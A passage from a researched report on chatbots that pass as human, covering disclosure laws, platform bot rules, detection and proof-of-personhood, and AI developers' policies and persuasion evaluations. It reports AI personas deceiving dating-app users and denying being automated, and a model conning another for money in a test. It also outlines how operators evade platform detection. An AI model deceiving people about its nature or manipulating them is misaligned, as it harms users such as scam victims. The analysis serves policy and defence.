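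### Federal rules, and the attempt to override the states

The United States has no general federal duty for a chatbot to identify itself. The FTC can act against deceptive practices in commerce, meaning those that create a false or misleading impression that would matter to a reasonable customer's decision. In 2014 the British company JDI Dating agreed to pay $616,165 after the FTC accused it of using fake, computer-generated profiles to get people to buy memberships. Ten years later the makers of NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, agreed to pay $5 million. The FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney had alleged, among other things, that the company sent users fake messages that seemed to come from real people and then sold subscriptions by promising to reveal who had written them.

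These cases show that American authorities don't need a chatbot law to pursue a business that sells access to invented people. The studio behind the 4,700 dating personas did much the same thing as JDI, but with better software. But in both cases the deception led customers to pay the company, and the FTC has little authority over a political campaign that wants only a vote.

The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, oversees separate rules for calls and texts. In February 2024 it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial", so callers generally need consent before using one. For texts, a sender needs consent when using an automatic dialling system, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates numbers randomly or in sequence. A campaign that works from a list of voters usually doesn't use such equipment. It can also have a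 person send the first text and let the AI answer the replies.

State laws may not last in their present form. The White House has tried since December 2025 to stop states from regulating AI separately. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but the federal government can challenge the statute in court.

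Congress could override state laws. A House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A duty to tell customers that Sam is a chatbot concerns the use of AI more than its development, so it might survive, depending on the final wording. Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

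### China and South Korea

China regulates labelling more directly. Since 2023, its rules on synthetic content have required services that simulate a person in conversation to carry a conspicuous label if they could confuse the public. Broader labelling rules for AI-generated text, images and sound took effect on 1 September 2025. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services that called for a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft would also have banned using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, which comes closer to regulating purpose than any of the American notice requirements.

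South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses must tell users in advance that a product or service relies on generative AI, and can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if they don't. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so for now compliance depends mainly on companies' willingness.

### Four chats

The same rules lead to very different results depending on who runs the agent. The comparison below covers recipients in the EU and the United States, and assumes that each agent hides that it is an AI.

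| Chat | Probably liable | Main rules in the EU | Main rules in the US | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena, run by a fraudster abroad | The fraudster | AI notice; ban on harmful manipulation; fraud | Fraud | Unlikely |
| Sam, a shop's sales bot | The provider in the EU; the shop under US and consumer law | AI notice; consumer law | State notice laws; FTC rules on deception | Realistic |
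| Dana, a campaign texter | The supplier in the EU; the campaign in California | AI notice; perhaps political advertising rules | California's bot law, if the content deceives | Possible, but usually too late |
| A hobbyist's agent that emails strangers | The provider, who may be the hobbyist | AI notice | Rules on commercial email, if it sells something | Unlikely |

The new laws are the least threat to Elena's operator, who is breaking the most laws. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU are the intended users, so it formally covers a scam compound in Cambodia. But a fine for a missing label won't deter somebody who already risks prison for fraud, and a European market regulator has no practical way to collect a fine from a person it can't identify. Regulators can't easily pursue the messaging service instead, because under the Commission's guidelines a company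 that only transmits other people's AI-generated messages is neither a provider nor a deployer.

The law is easiest to enforce in Sam's case. The shop has a name, a bank account and customers who can complain, and an official can check for a notice by opening the chat and asking about a sofa. The supplier that rented out the agent is equally easy to find. In Europe, the supplier would be the main target, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to stop all its customers from switching off the notice. That would achieve more than pursuing the shops one by one.

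Dana's messages leave a record on thousands of phones, and the campaign and its supplier are usually easy to trace. But by the time a voter has discovered that Dana is software, complained and waited for an investigation, the vote is over. A fine can discourage future campaigns, but it can't undo the result. In California, the campaign also has a good chance of avoiding liability if its claims are accurate.

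The AI Act exempts deployers who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way, but the exemption doesn't cover providers. A hobbyist who starts a ready-made agent and lets it write to philosophers therefore has no duty under the Act, while the company behind the agent must make sure it discloses that it is an AI. Someone who writes their own agent, as Alexander Yue did, might count as its provider and have the same duty. Yue's agent did disclose that it was an AI. An authority seems unlikely to pursue one polite email, but a host like iLands, whose agents send them in bulk, is a more plausible target.

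A US federal statute called CAN-SPAM requires commercial emails to have honest sender details, a postal address and a way to opt out, whether a person or a program writes them. It doesn't require an AI sender to disclose that it is an AI. A thank-you note to Rob Pike isn't commercial. The advertisement for a Dungeons & Dragons adventure that Valdris sent to Rascal News probably was, and an email offering paid research may be too.

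### Objections to mandatory notices

American critics of bot laws can appeal to the First Amendment, which restricts the government from compelling speech as well as censoring it. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. Dana's campaign could argue that readers can judge her traffic figures the same way. A rule that forces every bot to announce itself would also cover satire and fiction, where the announcement might ruin the work.

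Supporters can reply that the campaign could stay anonymous while disclosing that Dana is a program. Courts also give governments more room to regulate commercial speech. *Zauderer* (1985) allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception. A required notice on Sam's messages is therefore fairly likely to survive a legal challenge. A notice on political messages would be more vulnerable, and a European-style requirement that an agent name the person behind it would be more vulnerable still, because it would remove the anonymity that *McIntyre* protects. These limits make the narrow wording of California's law easier to understand, although that wording is also why the law covers so little.

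A more practical complaint is that only honest operators will obey. This could even help criminals. Suppose that 100 strangers write to Martin over a year and 20 of them are bots. If 15 of the bots start to carry labels, only 5 of the remaining 85 senders are bots, so the chance that an unlabelled stranger is a bot falls from 20% to about 6%. Martin would be right to trust unlabelled senders more on average, but the five unlabelled bots are likely to be the most dangerous.

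That is a good reason not to present labels as protection against fraud, but a weaker reason to abolish them, because Sam and Dana also deceive people, and they do respond to fines. With a clear duty to give notice, an authority also needs to prove only that the notice was missing, not that anyone lost money.

People who see too many notices may start to ignore them all. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and asks for notices in proportion to the risk. New York and Washington instead require reminders at fixed intervals, a rule that is easy to enforce but applies whether or not the user needs reminding. Wongbandue's chat with Billie was short enough that he might never have received a reminder under a three-hour rule. A rule requiring an honest answer each time he asked whether she was real would have served him better.

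## What do messaging platforms and AI developers do about it?

Messaging platforms label and restrict the bots that register with them, and AI developers forbid customers from passing a model off as a person. Neither measure does much to stop an operator who opens an ordinary account, gives it a woman's name and connects a model to it. The platform may notice the account's behavior and the developer may notice the model's messages, but each sees only part of the operation.

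### Rules for bots that register

Most platforms treat bots as a separate kind of account. Telegram's *Bots* explains that a bot shows the word "bot" in place of an online status and can't start a conversation. Someone has to message it or add it to a group first. Discord, where people chat on servers devoted to a game or hobby, puts an "APP" tag beside a bot's name. Its bots can write first to people who share a server with them, unless those people have turned such messages off. Discord also bans "self-bots", programs that operate an ordinary person's account.

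Reddit tightened its rules after the Zurich experiment. It began adding an "[App]" label to the profiles of automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. Under Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy*, developers must register an app to get the label, and the app needs a user's explicit consent before messaging them privately. An app account may only perform app functions, so a person and a program can't take turns using it. Social Media Today reports that Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said anyone who sees the label knows they are dealing with a machine. That is true, but the absence of a label is only weak evidence that an account is run by a person.

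On WhatsApp, a business can message people first only if they have agreed to hear from it, and only with templates that Meta has approved. Otherwise, it can only reply within 24 hours of the customer's last message. Messenger and Instagram have a similar window for businesses, and Meta requires bots on both to disclose that they are automated where the law requires it. Tinder expects every account to belong to a real person and doesn't allow bots.

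| Platform | Bots allowed | Label | May a bot write first? | May an AI answer from a person's own account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | For businesses | Business profile | Only to people who opted in | No, except on business accounts |
| Messenger and Instagram | Yes | Where the law requires it; Meta labels its own characters | Generally no; Meta's characters may follow up once | Instagram creators can offer a labelled AI version of themselves |
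| Telegram | Yes | "bot" | No | Yes |
| Discord | Yes | "APP" | Yes, within shared servers | No |
| Reddit | If registered | "[App]" | Only with explicit consent | No automation |
| Tinder | No | – | – | No |

Nearly all of these services would prohibit or fail to deliver the text about the limping dog if a registered bot sent it to Martin. Elena's operator avoids this by not registering a bot. X's *Developer Agreement* also requires labels on automated accounts, but the accounts that flirted with Álvaro Martínez Majado on X claimed to be women in his city.

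### A bot that answers in your name

Telegram has gone furthest in letting software write as a person. Its *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles* announced on 7 May 2026 that every user could connect a bot to their profile and let it answer messages on their behalf. Users choose which chats the bot can enter and can, for example, exclude all their contacts or limit it to new chats. The feature has honest uses, such as answering a plumber's customers at night.

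The rules for these bots protect the account's owner much better than the person who writes to it. The owner sees a bar at the top of every chat the bot manages, and Telegram's terms for developers forbid connected bots from hiding their activity from the owner. The section on connected bots doesn't forbid them from hiding it from the recipient. Telegram's *Connected business bots* explains that each reply carries a flag identifying the bot that sent it, so the recipient's app has the information it needs to label the reply, but the documentation doesn't require the app to do so.

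Telegram's connected-bot feature provides most of what an undisclosed agent needs, although the bot can reply only in private chats that have had an incoming message in the last 24 hours. Elena's operator could send the first text by hand and let the bot take over when Martin answered. Martin writes every morning, so the bot could keep replying. If he went quiet for a day, a person would have to write the next message. Telegram's bans on spam and scams would still apply to the account, and in the EU the bot's provider would probably have to make sure Martin knew he was dealing with an AI.

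Fraudsters can also use ordinary, labelled bots for tasks such as collecting money, where the bot doesn't need to pass as human. *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots* (Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found malicious bots that took payments and managed referrals for illicit businesses, including financial scams.

### The dispute over chatbots on WhatsApp

From 15 January 2026, WhatsApp's business terms barred AI companies from offering their technology there as the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", in wording quoted by 9to5Mac. This is WhatsApp's best-known restriction on AI, but it has little to do with deception. OpenAI confirmed that its ChatGPT contact on WhatsApp would stop working. Republic World's *WhatsApp Bans AI Bots like OpenAI and Perplexity* (2025) noted that bots serving a particular business could stay. A furniture shop could therefore keep Sam,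 its sales agent.

Competition regulators objected because the ban left Meta's own assistant as the only general-purpose one on the app. Meta then let rivals back in where the law required it, but charged them for each message. According to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), this began in Italy in February and in Brazil and the rest of the EU in March. Meta stopped charging in Europe on 13 May. Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that on 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' access until the Commission's investigation ends or until June 2029. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said the fee had been too high for competitors to sustain. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that European businesses that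 pay for WhatsApp would be subsidising OpenAI and other very large companies.

Meta had also argued that technical pressures justified the ban. The Commission rejected this argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Türkiye also became exempt from the ban in October 2026, with no charge for messages. The ban still stands in most other countries, including the United States.

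The ban applies to assistants that people seek out knowing they are AI, so they are about the least deceptive AI on the app. The Commission's order won't make Elena's job easier, because she uses an ordinary phone number and has never needed access to WhatsApp's business tools.

### What a platform can see

WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end: the sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. Because WhatsApp can't read the messages it delivers, it can't follow Gressel and colleagues' suggestion to scan Martin's chat on its servers for sudden intimacy followed by a turn to investments. Messenger also encrypts private chats this way by default. Telegram does so only in chats that users start as "secret", and its group chats aren't encrypted end to end, according to Open Terms Archive's *Telegram prohibits collecting data for AI use*. Discord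 and Reddit can read text messages on their services.

Encryption hides what people write, but WhatsApp can still see when an account registered, how many strangers it has written to, how many of them answered and how many blocked it. WhatsApp can therefore tell, without reading any messages, that a day-old account is suspicious if it texts 500 strangers, gets five replies and is blocked by 40 people. When a user reports an account, WhatsApp also receives the last few messages that the account sent them.

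An operator can make these signs much fainter by spreading the same 500 texts over 50 accounts. Each account then writes to only ten strangers, as someone selling a sofa might. Once Martin has replied, the platform has hardly anything left to notice, because two accounts that exchange messages every morning for three weeks look like friends. If he reports Elena in the third week, the last few messages may be about something as harmless as his breakfast. The platform therefore has its best chance of catching a romance scam in the first hours, when the texts go out in bulk. After that, the scam becomes harder to detect and more dangerous to the victim.

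Sending patterns are also better evidence of bulk messaging than of AI. Graham and Carlon (2026) studied repetitive posting on Reddit in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot* and stress that people also do it by hand, for various reasons. A platform that bans accounts for repetition will catch some of those people and may miss a language model that words every message differently.

Platforms can get around encryption by checking messages on the recipient's own phone, where they are already readable. Google's Messages app does this on some Android phones, warning people about texts that resemble known scams without sending the conversation to Google. This could help Martin when Elena brings up her uncle's trading site, but it probably wouldn't help him before then.

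### What removal figures leave out

Platforms remove millions of accounts and groups each year. Telegram blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, according to *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don’t use Telegram* (Ancell, 2026). Reddit removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, or some 36 million a year, according to *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (Shopifreaks, 2026). Meta said that in the first half of 2025 it took down 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres.

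These totals aren't comparable because they count different things. Telegram's figure covers groups and channels, so it includes no private conversations. Reddit's combines bots with spammers of every kind. None of them shows how many accounts used a language model, how many belonged to real people banned by mistake, or how many belonged to operators returning under a new name.

The most important omission from transparency reports is the number of accounts that the platform missed. The Zurich experiment is a rare case in which outsiders know this number. Reddit caught 21 of the 34 accounts (62%) and missed 13.

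It would also help to know how many people an account reaches before its removal. Suppose two platforms each remove a million accounts a year, one after an average of 20 messages and the other after 2,000. Both would publish the same figure, but the first platform's users would have received 20 million unwanted messages and the second's 2 billion.

### Proving that you are a person

If platforms can't reliably spot machines, they could ask people to prove they are human. Reddit has begun to do this for a few accounts. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* describes prompts for accounts that seem "fishy", for instance because they show signs of automated posting. Accounts that fail may face restrictions. Reddit wants to confirm that a person is there without learning who they are, and according to Biometric Update, it would use government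 identity documents only if it had to.

Its preferred method is a passkey, a secret code stored on a phone or computer that the owner unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. A passkey shows that somebody was probably holding the device, but not that this person has only one account or will write the messages. The Zurich researchers, who read every comment before posting it, could have passed this check on all 34 accounts.

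Stronger systems are designed to give each person only one credential. World ID, which Reddit is considering, does this by photographing people's eyes.

1. A device scans the person's irises and turns the pattern into a code.
2. The system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled, and refuses anyone who appears twice.
3. The person's phone creates a secret number, and the system adds a scrambled version of it to a public list of enrolled people.
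4. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a mathematical proof that its secret matches an entry on the list, without revealing which one.
5. The phone also produces a code that is always the same for that website but different for every other. The website can spot a second account by the same person, but two websites can't compare codes to follow someone between them.

In principle, then, Martin could show a dating site that he is a person, and one it hasn't seen before, without giving his name. The privacy risk comes mainly from the iris scan. People can't change their irises if someone misuses the scan, and they have to trust the company's account of what it keeps. Spain's data-protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting such data in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete what it had gathered there.

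Any such system also shuts out some people, who may live far from a scanner, own an old phone, have an eye condition or refuse to take part. A person whom a website bans by mistake is worse off than before, because the one-account rule that keeps spammers from returning also keeps that person from opening a new account.

Operators could also rent credentials from real people. Suppose an operator pays a stranger $30 to use a credential and runs 50 conversations on the account. That adds 60 cents to each conversation and, in the earlier invented example of automated fraud, raises the break-even loss per victim from $200 to $260, which would hardly deter the operator. But if the platform bans the account after ten wrong-number texts, each text costs $3, and at one reply per hundred texts, each reply costs $300. Proof of personhood would work much better against bulk texting than against a long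 courtship, but only if the platform catches the bulk texting quickly.

Scam compounds may not have to pay at all, since they hold thousands of people whose faces and eyes they can use. The Chinese dating studio that Anthropic banned also employed real people. Tinder has started asking new users in several countries for a short video selfie, which it compares with their photos and with other accounts. That should stop Elena from using a stranger's pictures. It wouldn't stop an operator who hired a woman to open the account and then connected a model to it, because a check at sign-up can't show who writes the messages afterwards.

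### What developers forbid, and what they train

The main AI developers all have rules against passing AI off as human. OpenAI's terms of use forbid users from representing output as "human-generated when it was not". Google's prohibited use policy has a similar rule, but only for cases where the aim is to deceive. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using a model to convince someone that they are talking to a person, and requires consumer chatbots to disclose at the start of a session that they are AI. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models forbids users from representing the output as human-generated.

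Elena and Dana both break all of these rules, and Dana's campaign would also break OpenAI's separate ban on political campaigning. A chatbot that discloses that it is an AI but quietly favours its operator's products may not break any of the rules on posing as human.

A rule of this kind applies to the customer, and the developer enforces it by finding the people who break it and closing their accounts. This is how OpenAI and Anthropic caught the scam networks described earlier. The developer can act only after someone has broken the rule, and the networks can open new accounts. Training changes what the model does in every conversation, whether or not anyone at the company is watching. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describes the behaviour Anthropic aims for in training. Claude may play a persona with another name, but it should never deny being an AI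 to someone who sincerely wants to know, and a business that builds on Claude can't switch this off.

Training is less dependable than that sentence suggests. Three months later, thousands of Claude personas were courting people on the studio's dating apps under instructions never to admit that they were automated. Older models also kept up a human persona when questioned. Training is difficult partly because the model has to work out whether a question is sincere. Someone enjoying an interactive romance novel may ask "Are you real?" and want the character to say yes, but Wongbandue asked much the same thing because he was about to catch a train. A model trained to break character at every such question would spoil the story for many users, while one trained to stay in character would deceive the few who most need the truth.

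Downloadable models weaken both kinds of protection. Someone who runs Llama on their own computer has agreed to Meta's licence, but Meta can't see the conversations and has no account to close. They can also retrain the model, which may stop it from disclosing that it is an AI and from refusing requests. A syndicate whose accounts keep getting closed may accept a somewhat weaker model and the trouble of running it. A careless operator will probably keep using ChatGPT, so the networks that developers catch are likely to be the less careful ones.

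### Persuasion as a tracked danger

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model reaches a certain level. They disagree about whether to include persuasion among those abilities.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. A model rated "medium" if it was about as persuasive as ordinary human writing, and "high" if it could match something like a national political campaign. OpenAI said it wouldn't release a model that remained above medium after safeguards. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would address the risk through measures including its rules on how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

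There is a reasonable case for the change. A stolen password or a dangerous virus can do great harm at once, while persuasion mostly does its damage slowly and through many people, so a company has time to notice and respond. It is also hard to say when persuasiveness becomes dangerous, since good teachers are persuasive too. But OpenAI removed the category about a year before Hackenburg and colleagues found AI outperforming professional canvassers. Under the old framework, the company would have had to decide after a result like that whether its models had passed "medium", which it no longer has to do.

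The tests from that period are still informative. In one, OpenAI had its models reply to old posts from r/changemyview and asked people to compare these replies with ones from forum members. A reply by the reasoning model o1 was rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80–90% of the time. Nobody posted the models' replies, so OpenAI could study much the same question as the Zurich researchers without deceiving anyone. However, the test measured raters' judgements, not whether a reply changed the original poster's mind.

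Another test came closer to fraud. One model played a con artist and tried to get money from a second model, GPT-4o, which had been told it had $100. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of these conversations, often by asking for just a few dollars. It is hard to know what this implies for Martin, who, unlike GPT-4o, has savings to lose and a daughter he can ask for advice.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", meaning a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Google reported two months later that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are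 part of the same line of work.

A threshold that high excludes most of what has gone wrong so far. The dating studio's personas ran on models that nobody had rated as dangerously manipulative, yet they kept people buying coins. Billie's case involved only a few flirtatious texts and an address. Such cases depend on who is writing to whom and under what pretence, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

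European rules give companies less choice about whether to assess the risk of manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta, whose chatbot invited Wongbandue to New York, declined. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that it had removed from its own framework three months earlier.
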